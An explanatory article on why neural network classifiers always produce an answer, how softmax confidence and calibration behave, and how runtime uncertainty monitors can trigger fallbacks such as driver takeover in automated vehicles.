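# Why neural networks always give an answer, and how self-monitoring can hand control to a human

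## What does it mean that a neural network always gives an answer?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which engineers set by training the network on examples. In most deployed systems the weights then stay fixed, and the network turns any input of the right format, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "car". It does this even when the input resembles none of the training examples, and the label looks the same either way. Self-monitoring addresses this by adding a second component, the monitor, which estimates how likely the network's output is to be wrong while the system is running. If an error is likely enough, the system uses a fallback instead of the output. In a car, the fallback may be an automatic stop or a takeover request, which is a signal for the driver to resume control.

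### From raw scores to a label

The easiest network to analyse is a classifier, which assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Take a list of three: car, pedestrian and cyclist. For each image the last layer of the network produces three raw scores, one per class (the technical literature calls them logits). A raw score can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a better match with what the network learned about that class. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For a list of K classes with raw scores a_1 to a_K:

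softmax value of class k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a_1) + … + exp(a_K))

The system outputs the class with the largest softmax value, and that value is the network's confidence. For raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the softmax values are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and they stay the same after subtracting 10 from each score.

| Class | Raw score | Exponential | Share | Score minus 10 | Exponential | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
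| Car | 4 | 54.60 | 94% | −6 | 0.002479 | 94% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 2.72 | 5% | −9 | 0.000123 | 5% |
| Cyclist | 0 | 1.00 | 2% | −10 | 0.000045 | 2% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) The subtraction multiplies all three exponentials by the same tiny factor, and the division cancels it. Softmax therefore depends only on the gaps between scores. *The Z-loss* (2016) points out that widening those gaps changes the result. Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0, for example, raises the share for car to 99.7%.

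Softmax discards how strong the evidence was overall. In an invented example with three classes, scores of 4, 1 and 0 would fit an image with clear car features, while scores of −6, −9 and −10 would fit an image that matches none of the classes, with car the least bad match. Both come out as "car, 94%". *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier gave a confidence of 1.0 to a photograph from that collection and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The raw scores differed much more. The logarithm of their summed exponentials, which reflects the overall height of the scores, was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number. (In the invented example it would be 4.07 and −5.93.)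 *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still treated this loss of information as a reason to look beyond the largest softmax value.

Picking the largest value is one possible rule. Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) note in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* that this rule treats every confusion as equally bad. Suppose an engineer rates a missed pedestrian as 30 times worse than any other mistake. With the shares above, the expected loss is about 1.4 for outputting "car" and about 0.95 for outputting "pedestrian", so the system should output "pedestrian" even though its share is only 5%. The system still outputs a label under either rule.

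### The closed list

This calculation produces a label for every input. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so the total is positive and the division always works. One of the three numbers is always the largest, and if two tie for largest, the software picks one by a fixed convention. A black frame from a covered lens goes through the same steps as a sharp picture of a car. Since the three shares sum to one, the confidence is never below a third.

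If a deer stands in front of the camera, the output will still be car, pedestrian or cyclist, because the list has no deer. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) show a classifier for a thousand everyday categories labelling a picture of rocks "baseball" and a fish from outside the class list "hammerhead". An extra class called "other" works for whatever the engineers thought to collect examples of, but no collection holds every possible unknown object. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) makes the same objection to the "background" class in some object detectors.

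*Recognition Awareness* (2021) interprets a softmax value as the probability of a class *given that* the input belongs to one of the known classes. Under this interpretation, "94% car" assumes that the input belongs to a known class, which is false for the deer. The three percentages don't show whether that assumption is true.

Models that match pictures to text let an operator type in any class names, but Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that these models are still limited to a closed list, now set by the operator instead of the training data. They gave six such classifiers 50,000 pictures from 1,000 categories, deleting the correct name from the list each time, and every model mislabelled all 50,000. This result was certain in advance because the test imposed no minimum score, so a better model of the same design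 would do no better. Supplying far more names led to more misclassifications.

### Why a detector is different

An object detector, the kind of network that locates road users in an image or a laser scan, can return nothing. It starts from candidate boxes, usually about a thousand according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), and each box has a score. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold, and if none are left, the list of detected objects is empty.

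With an empty list, the planning software steers as though the road were free, so the list does not serve as the "I don't know" that a classifier lacks. It is a decision too, and a wrong one if a pedestrian is standing there. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes such failures as silent, because the planning software gets no indication that anything is missing. A miss may not even produce a weak candidate box, and then there is no low confidence value to inspect.

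Misses of this sort are common enough to matter. In the test data that Yatbaz and colleagues used, an established laser-scan detector failed to match at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car in 918 of 6,019 frames, about 15%. That count includes objects that the detector found but placed more than three metres off. Unfamiliar objects can produce an empty result more often than not. Montoya and colleagues looked at a detector trained on driving scenes and then run on pictures meant to contain only objects outside its class list. In one set, it detected nothing in 59% of the pictures. In a sense the detector was working as intended, since training teaches it to ignore whatever is not on its list, and most lists don't include fallen trees.

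Missing an object in a single frame usually does no harm, because tracking software carries the object's position forward across short gaps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker stops tracking a stopped car ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

### Always answering is not the same as always being confident

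A neural network classifier always produces an answer because of how it is constructed, so no experiment is needed to show this. People often merge this with a second claim, that the classifier gives its answer with high confidence even when the answer is wrong. That depends on how trained networks behave, and only measurement can test it, because the construction allows any confidence from an even split up to almost 100%. Measurements have found exceptions to the second claim.

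*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that correctly classified inputs tend to get higher top softmax values than inputs that are misclassified or out-of-distribution (of a kind not represented in the training data). Confidence therefore carries some information. The paper also explains that an even split is uncommon for unfamiliar inputs because the exponentials in softmax magnify small differences between scores. In the example above, a gap of three points between car and pedestrian becomes a ratio of twenty to one. Bendale and Boult also saw lower confidence on some images from unknown classes, but only a small fraction of unknown inputs came out as uncertain as one would hope. Both results are about a decade old, and the size of the problem in newer networks has to be measured separately.

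These early findings suggest that confidence is related to correctness, but not every unfamiliar input gets a low value. Engineers can therefore use confidence to help monitor a network, but a simple cut-off on it would not be enough.

### The argument for a monitor

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, give a compact statement of the case for self-monitoring. It goes roughly like this:

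1. Errors cannot be excluded. Some inputs are ambiguous, and no training set covers every combination of weather, light and traffic. In their words, "while the probability of an error can be low, it is never zero".
2. The network does not hold back its errors. A person facing a hard case may decline to judge, whereas a network calculates a prediction for any input, however uncertain that prediction is.
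3. A system that trusts every output will therefore sooner or later act on a wrong one, unless another component intervenes. That component is the monitor (they call it a supervisor). It computes an uncertainty score for each input and withholds the output when the score passes a threshold, which is known as abstention.
4. Withholding an output does not stop a moving car. The monitor needs a fallback to trigger, such as pulling over at the side of the street or passing the image to a human.

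Two incidents illustrate what can happen when a neural network always gives an answer. A self-driving car hit an overturned truck, probably because its training data included too few overturned trucks. An online photo service labelled a picture of a Black person as a gorilla, and the company then deleted that label from the list of possible outputs. Deleting a label prevents that wrong answer, but it also prevents every correct use of the label, and the network still gives the next unfamiliar picture one of the remaining labels.

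The right fallback depends on how much time there is. Weiss and Tonella (2022) suggest in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, an extended version of the work, that a car could switch on its warning lights and slowly stop, while a system that reads medical scans can leave a doubtful one to a doctor. A customer-facing service can ask the user for more information and try again.

The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The other two show that a system needs a monitor, but not that a good enough monitor exists. A monitor is useful only if its score tends to be worse for wrong outputs than for right ones and the fallback is safer than the error it replaces. An unnecessary stop in a motorway lane, for example, is itself dangerous. Weiss and Tonella observe that nearly all evaluations test whether the monitor flags wrong network outputs, although its purpose is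 to prevent failures of the whole system. Wrong outputs and system failures are correlated, but flagging an output does not guarantee that the system avoids a crash.

### Two sources of doubt

The doubt that a monitor is meant to measure has two sources. Data uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. Weiss and Tonella give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4, where only the writer knows which. More training would not help, and the only remedy is a better input. Model uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned. Their example is the number four written as a Roman numeral, which is clear to a human reader but which a network trained only on Arabic digits has no basis for recognizing. More and better training data would in principle remove this kind of doubt, but the range of possible inputs is too large for anyone to cover.

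A distant silhouette at dusk that might be a pedestrian or a cyclist creates data uncertainty, which the next few frames may resolve as the car gets closer. An overturned truck creates model uncertainty if the network's training data included very few of them, and more frames of the same truck may not help. Softmax values do not distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. An even split between two classes can come from a blurred but familiar object or from a sharp picture of something new, and an input from outside the class list may produce no visible sign of uncertainty, as in the house number example.

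### Who watches the road and who takes over

Whether a human is available as the fallback depends on the type of driving system. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, publishes the usual reference, a voluntary standard called *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to the roles of the human and the system. Three of these levels matter for self-monitoring.

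| Level | Who must watch the road | Who must take over when the automation cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, all the time | The driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | The system, while it is engaged | The driver, after a takeover request |
| 4, high automation | The system, within its permitted conditions | The system itself |

CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) describes Levels 3 and 4 as differing largely in their fallback. A Level 3 system hands control back to the driver when it malfunctions or leaves the conditions it was built for, and it must give an inattentive driver some time to get ready. If the driver does not respond, the car may still act on its own, and SAE International gives stopping in the lane as an example. A Level 4 system must always be able to reach a safe state without a driver's help, through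 a minimal risk manoeuvre that is often a controlled stop.

The levels describe what each party is supposed to do. SAE International states explicitly that a driver who stops watching the road while a lower-level system is engaged still has the duty to watch it.

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to notice the pedestrian whether or not the monitor raises an alarm, so the monitor backs up a human who should already be looking. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to look away. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the monitor misses that error, the driver gets no takeover request and may not see the pedestrian either.

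## Why is the answer so often given with high confidence?

If the network labels the deer in front of the camera "cyclist" with 45% confidence, a monitor that checks confidence has a good chance of rejecting the label, but at 99% it will accept it. High confidence in wrong answers has two main sources. Training keeps raising confidence after the network has learned to classify its training examples, and many common network designs become more confident as an input moves far away from those examples. Both effects have exceptions, and some newer networks are less confident than they should be.

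### Measuring calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of answers it gets right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80% each, of which 80 should be correct. As a formula, perfect calibration means that for every value p between 0 and 1:

P(output is correct, given that confidence = p) = p

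An overconfident network is right less often than its confidence suggests, and an underconfident one is right more often.

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence. The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

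ECE = sum over all bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented example with 100 predictions in three bins.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 42 | 84% | 11 points | 5.5 points |
| 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 55% | 13 | 65% | 10 points | 2.0 points |

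The ECE is 9 percentage points. This network is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest. Its average confidence of 81% is only 5 points above its overall accuracy of 76%, because the gap in the lowest bin partly cancels the other two. The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in different bins don't cancel, but it also doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

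A low ECE does not make confidence useful to a monitor. If the same network gave a confidence of 76% for every input, its ECE would be zero, but the monitor could not separate the 24 wrong answers in every 100 from the 76 right ones. Separating them requires good ranking, meaning higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, which ECE does not measure.

The ECE is also hard to estimate. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) explain that the estimate can be too low because gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel inside a bin, or too high because bins with few predictions have noisy accuracies. In one of their comparisons, more accurate networks looked better calibrated with one number of bins and worse calibrated with another. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore also uses the Brier score, which is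 based on the squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes and needs no bins. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard correction methods also assume one correct label per example, even where human annotators disagree.

### What training rewards

Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss. For a single training example, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the softmax value the network gives to the correct class. The loss is large when that value is close to zero and approaches zero as the value approaches one.

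If the object in the earlier example, with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, really is a car, the loss is 0.066 at the original confidence of 93.6%. Doubling the scores raises the confidence to 99.7% and lowers the loss to 0.003. Doubling them again lowers it to about 0.000006. The label was right from the start, so these reductions come entirely from higher confidence. Scaling up the scores can always lower the loss further, because the softmax value approaches one without reaching it. Training can widen the gaps between the scores in this way by enlarging the weights in the last layer.

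Doubling the scores increases the loss when the answer is wrong. If the object is actually a pedestrian, the loss rises from 3.1 to 6.0. Mistakes on the training examples therefore limit how far confidence can rise before the overall training loss increases. A large network can learn to classify almost all of its training examples correctly, which largely removes this limit, but it will still make mistakes on new images. If 10 out of 100 new images with these scores are not cars, the right confidence is 90%. The original scores give a confidence of 93.6%, which is close, while the doubled scores give one that is almost 10 points too high.

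Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network they trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the loss on test images rose while the share misclassified fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who chose the most accurate version would therefore have got worse probabilities.

Minderer and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, the cross-entropy loss is lowest for a perfectly calibrated network, so overconfidence should not occur. Real training sets are finite, but memorization of training examples does not fully explain overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier, is overconfident even with a large dataset and few adjustable values.

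Label smoothing, a widely used training technique, limits how far apart training pushes the scores. It replaces the training target "100% car" with a slightly less certain one, such as 93.3% car and 3.3% for each of the other two classes. The loss is then lowest when the score for car is about 3.3 points above the others, and a wider gap increases the loss.

### How overconfident are networks in practice?

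The claim that modern networks are overconfident goes back mainly to Guo and colleagues, who compared a small network of an older design with the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was far above its accuracy, with an ECE of 16.5 points. Across most of their image and text datasets, the ECE was between 4 and 10 points. One exception was a network that read house numbers, which had an ECE of 0.4 points, although it also made very few mistakes.

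They found that calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and batch normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training. It also got worse with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that any of these factors caused the problem, but the pattern fits the explanation above, because a bigger network with less restraint on its weights can push the training loss lower.

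In their remedy, temperature scaling, an engineer divides all the trained network's raw scores by one fixed number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "car" drops from 94% to 74%. The order of the scores stays the same, so the label and the accuracy do not change, though with a fixed cut-off the system would now reject more outputs. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points. Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled examples and the later inputs come from the same source, which may not hold when a car drives into fog.

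In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 design families. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks from 2017. Earlier designs relied on convolution, which scans an image with small filters, but two of the best recent families, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, do not use it. Neither network size nor the amount of training data fully explained the differences. Increasing the training data for one family from 1.3 million to 300 million images barely changed its calibration after temperature scaling. Most of the networks were still slightly overconfident on familiar images, and became more so on images with blur, noise or other damage.

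One family in this study was clearly underconfident, and it was the only one trained with label smoothing. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the newer designs were underconfident. The table compares some of their results with those from 2017.

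| Network | Test images | Tendency | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | Overconfident | 16.5 points | 1.3 points | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | Overconfident | 5.5 points | 1.9 points | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet | Overconfident | 3.8 points | 2.1 points | Hekler and colleagues |
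| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | Underconfident | 9.4 points | 1.6 points | Hekler and colleagues |

The two teams formed their bins differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Of the two networks in the table from Hekler and colleagues, ConvNeXt was more accurate (86.2% against 81.8%), but its confidence was further from its actual accuracy. Its confidence was too low, which in a car would mean unnecessary takeover requests rather than missed warnings.

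Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on images altered with fog, snow, blur and similar effects. As the alterations became more severe, the ECE of the older networks rose, as in earlier studies, while the ECE of the newer ones fell. Minderer and colleagues had already explained, for their underconfident family, how this can happen without greater robustness. Altering an image usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a network that is too cautious on clear images becomes better calibrated on altered ones. Hekler and colleagues accept that this offset explains part of their result.

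It also explains why recalibration can backfire. Temperature scaling corrects an underconfident network by raising its confidence, but on badly damaged images the extra confidence is unwarranted. At the highest level of damage, it made EVA's ECE 3.4 points worse than no correction. An engineer who tunes T on clear daytime images could make such a network's confidence less reliable in a snowstorm.

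These findings may not extend beyond ImageNet. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the same designs on medical images, Vision Transformer and BEiT were worse calibrated than the convolutional networks. On skin images with added damage, calibration error grew along with classification error for every design, including the newer ones. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training, particularly on huge numbers of similar pictures, and not from the designs. They did not test which part of the training is responsible. It is therefore fair to call the networks of 2017 overconfident, but an engineer has to measure whether a newer network is, using the kind of images it will process in use.

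### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

All of these tests used images that belong to one of the network's classes. Networks can also be highly confident about inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a large group of networks, multiplying almost any input by a big enough number brings the confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

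The group consists of ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a small operation that many networks apply between layers. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Everything else in such a network amounts to multiplying by fixed weights and adding constants, or to picking the largest of several values. For any given input, some ReLUs let their number through and the others output zero. While this pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to a single linear calculation. The number of possible patterns is finite, so the network divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. In region r, the raw scores for an input x are:

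f(x) = V_r x + a_r

V_r is a table of numbers with one row per class, and a_r is a list of constants. Such a function is called piecewise linear (strictly, piecewise affine, because of the constants).

The theorem has one condition, which is that in no region does V_r contain two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, however small, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that

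softmax value of class k at the input αx ≥ 1 − ε

and this value tends to one as α grows without limit. The points αx form a straight line, or ray, that starts at the origin (the input in which every number is zero) and passes through x. The proof follows this ray outwards:

1. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back to it later, so beyond some distance it must stay in one region for good.
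2. In that last region, the score of each class changes at a constant rate along the ray. The rate for class k is the product of row k of V_r with x.
3. Because no two rows are identical, one class has a higher rate than all the others, except for inputs that happen to lie exactly on a boundary where two rates are equal. These exceptions have zero volume, which is why the theorem says "almost every".
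4. The gap between this class and each of the others then grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the confidence tends to one.

Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant, and a violation would exempt only the inputs in the affected region.

An example with two classes, A and B, and a single input number x shows the effect. Suppose the training examples lie between 0 and 6, and the score of A minus the score of B is 0.5x − 1. The network switches from B to A at x = 2. With two classes, the confidence in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−score difference)).

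| x | Score difference | Confidence | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 10 | 4 | 98% | 88% |
| 30 | 14 | above 99.999% | 99.9% |
| 58 | 28 | above 99.999% | above 99.999% |

The network is moderately confident at x = 4, which is similar to some of its training examples, and almost certain at x = 30, which is far from all of them. This happens because the score difference measures how far the input lies from the boundary between A and B, and an input can be far from that boundary without being close to any example of A.

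Temperature scaling cannot remove the effect, as the last column shows. Dividing by 2 halves every difference, but the halved differences still grow without limit. The network now reaches the same confidence at x = 58 that it previously reached at x = 30. A higher temperature moves this point further out and also lowers the confidence for familiar inputs. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the far-away input scores higher than any training example.

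### What happens with real images

The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues state. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Multiplying a photograph by a large number would push most of its pixels above the maximum, and the result would no longer be an image. Experiments are needed to show whether a network reaches high confidence within the permitted range.

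Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for the worst case by making random changes to images and keeping those that raised a network's confidence. A network that read handwritten digits soon gave 99.99% confidence to patterns that no human would recognize as digits. The method worked less well on a network trained on ImageNet, where noise-like images reached a median confidence of only 21.59%, although a few classes exceeded 99%. Images with regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% on the same network. Both networks are long obsolete. Because the search selected for high confidence, it could show that such images exist, but not how often a camera would produce one.

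Hein and colleagues also tried scaling random noise images by increasing factors until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the training data. When they then cut all pixel values back to the permitted range, so that the inputs were valid images again, the confidence stayed above 95% in at least 98.7% of cases.

The table below gives the average confidence measured in the ordinary case, where a network comes across unrelated pictures. The first column of figures is for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. The other two are for networks that were specially trained to be less confident on noise.

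| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise (CEDA) | Training with worst-case noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar classes) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other classes) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

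CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network that couldn't tell them apart would give 10% to each. The ordinary network's confidence was far above 10% on all the unrelated images. It was lower than on familiar images, but the scores overlapped heavily. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. Results varied with the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 46% on noise, and a threshold set the same way would have rejected practically all of it.

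### Training the network to be less sure

The two special training methods in the table change the network itself. In CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), half of the images in each training step are noise, and the loss includes a penalty for high confidence on them. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) first searches for a small alteration to each noise image that raises the confidence as much as possible, then applies the penalty to the altered image. Neither method noticeably harmed accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.9% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.4% with ACET.

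Both methods worked well on noise and on house numbers, but did almost nothing for CIFAR-100 and classrooms. Those pictures have the textures and shapes of ordinary photographs, so learning to distrust noise does not help. *Uncertainties we can rely on*, an article by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives a simple example of this harder problem. A network that knows only dogs and domestic cats will probably label a jaguar as a cat, with very high confidence, because it has learned only to judge which class an image resembles more, and a jaguar looks much more like a cat than a dog. The jaguar is not far from the training data in the sense of the theorem. Most surprises on the road, such as an overturned truck, are of this kind.

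The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. In the scaling experiment, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but did not change for CIFAR-100.

A different kind of network avoids the problem by design. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each raw score is a weighted sum of terms of the form exp(−γ × squared distance to a training example). Every term shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from the training data, so all scores become nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a share of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away is far enough. Every share is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

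r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, for example, r has to be about 2.5, and beyond that distance the confidence never exceeds 51%. So it is possible for a classifier to become unsure far from its training data. Hein and colleagues left it as an open problem to prove something similar for a class of neural networks.

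### Adding a class for everything else

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) presents a partial solution called PreLoad, which adds an extra class for "none of the above". The score of an ordinary extra class would grow at a constant rate along the ray, like the others, so one of the original classes could still grow faster. PreLoad instead squares the internal values that the other scores use, multiplies each square by a positive weight, and adds the results. This score eventually exceeds any score that grows at a constant rate.

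In the two-class case above, let the score of B be 0, the score of A be 0.5x − 1 and the extra score be 0.03x² − 5. The share for A is still 73% at x = 4 and 98% at x = 10. At x = 30, the extra class scores 22 and A scores 14, so the share for A falls to 0.03%. Rashid and colleagues prove that with this addition, the confidence in an original class can no longer tend to one along any ray. For ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, they also prove that for almost every input, the extra class eventually has the highest score as the input is scaled up.

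They tested this on noise images multiplied by 10,000, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Standard networks accepted more than 99% of the far-away inputs, and PreLoad accepted none, on all five datasets. Results with an ordinary extra class varied erratically with the dataset and the training run. A fine-tuned version of Liu and colleagues' method, which uses the overall height of the raw scores, accepted all of the far-away inputs on four of the five datasets.

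The squared score mattered much less on realistic unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the standard network accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images on average, while PreLoad and the ordinary extra class each accepted 6%. With CIFAR-100, they accepted 77%, 26% and 28% respectively. Both kinds of extra class had also trained on 300,000 additional pictures as examples of "none of the above", which probably accounts for most of the improvement. The proof covers only inputs extremely far from the training data, so it gives no guarantee for an overturned truck.

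Some networks do not need the squared score. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network separately for each input, keeps the raw scores within fixed limits, so confidence cannot keep rising toward 100%. Vision Transformers use this technique. Batch normalization does not limit the scores in this way, because it relies on averages from the training data, and an unfamiliar input can still produce extreme values. Even with layer normalization, confidence can be very high. If the scores for two classes could differ by at most 14, confidence could still exceed 99.999%.

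## How can a classifier's own signals show that it may be wrong?

While a car is driving, its monitor has no correct labels to compare with the network's outputs, so it has to rely on signals that tend to accompany errors. The most obvious signal is the network's confidence, but this can be high for wrong answers. Other signals come from running the network several times, training it to output a reliability estimate, or inspecting the values inside it. Each signal responds to some causes of error and misses others.

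### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Several of these signals detect unfamiliar inputs, which is not the same as predicting errors. A classifier trained to recognize cars, pedestrians and cyclists using only summer pictures illustrates the difference.

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A car in daylight, labelled "car" | A pedestrian at dusk, labelled "cyclist" |
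| Unfamiliar input | A car covered in snow, labelled "car" | A deer, labelled "cyclist" |

A monitor should flag the errors in the right-hand column, whereas a detector of unfamiliar inputs flags the whole bottom row. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the network mislabels 30 of them and 45 of the 900 familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch only 30 of the 75 errors, and 70 of its 100 alarms would be unnecessary. The two tasks coincide only for objects outside the class list, such as the deer, because every label the network can give them is wrong.

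In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2023), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues criticise research on detecting failures, which is split among four fields that each test their methods with their own measures and baselines. They argue that for most applications it is unrealistic to assume that errors arise only when an input differs from the training data in a way that changes the correct label, such as a deer instead of a cyclist. Inputs can also differ in ways that leave the label unchanged, such as snow on a car.

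The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of ranking. Applied to error prediction, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Softmax values

The cheapest signals use the softmax values that the network has already calculated. Weiss and Tonella tested three of them: the highest value, the gap between the two highest values, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread:

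entropy = −(p_1 × ln p_1 + … + p_K × ln p_K)

Shares of 94%, 5% and 2% for car, pedestrian and cyclist give an entropy of 0.27, while an even split gives 1.10, the maximum for three classes. The three signals always rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are more. For example, shares of 50/50/0 and 50/25/25 have the same highest value, but the first looks more doubtful by the gap between the top two shares, and the second looks more doubtful by entropy.

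These signals add almost nothing to the running time. They respond to data uncertainty if the network has learned to divide its shares among plausible classes, but they can miss model uncertainty because an unfamiliar object may produce one dominant share.

### Several answers to the same image

Training normally produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training examples about as well. A Bayesian neural network takes this into account by giving every possible set of weights θ a probability, based on the training data D:

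p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(θ) is how plausible the weights were before training, and p(D | θ) is how well they explain the data. The network's prediction is the average of the predictions from all sets of weights, each counted in proportion to its probability. Sets that agree on the training examples may disagree about an object unlike any of them, and this disagreement indicates model uncertainty. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so engineers use a small sample of networks instead.

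Monte Carlo dropout obtains the sample from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets each neuron's output to zero with some probability, such as 20%, at every training step. Engineers usually switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times with different neurons set to zero each time, and compare the answers. This needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout.

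A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights, so they end up with different final weights. Each additional network requires more computation for training and more storage.

Both methods multiply the computation needed at run time. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 dropout runs or 20 networks gave results close to those of much larger samples. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 20 runs in a row take 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but needs more hardware.

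The way the monitor combines the answers also affects how well the sample reveals doubt. The following invented example uses 20 answers for each of two images, one of a silhouette at dusk and one of a person on an electric scooter, which the training data did not include.

| | Silhouette at dusk | Person on a scooter |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 answers | All 55% pedestrian, 45% cyclist | 11 say 99% pedestrian, 9 say 99% cyclist |
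| Average share for pedestrian | 55% | 55% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Variation ratio | 0% | 45% |
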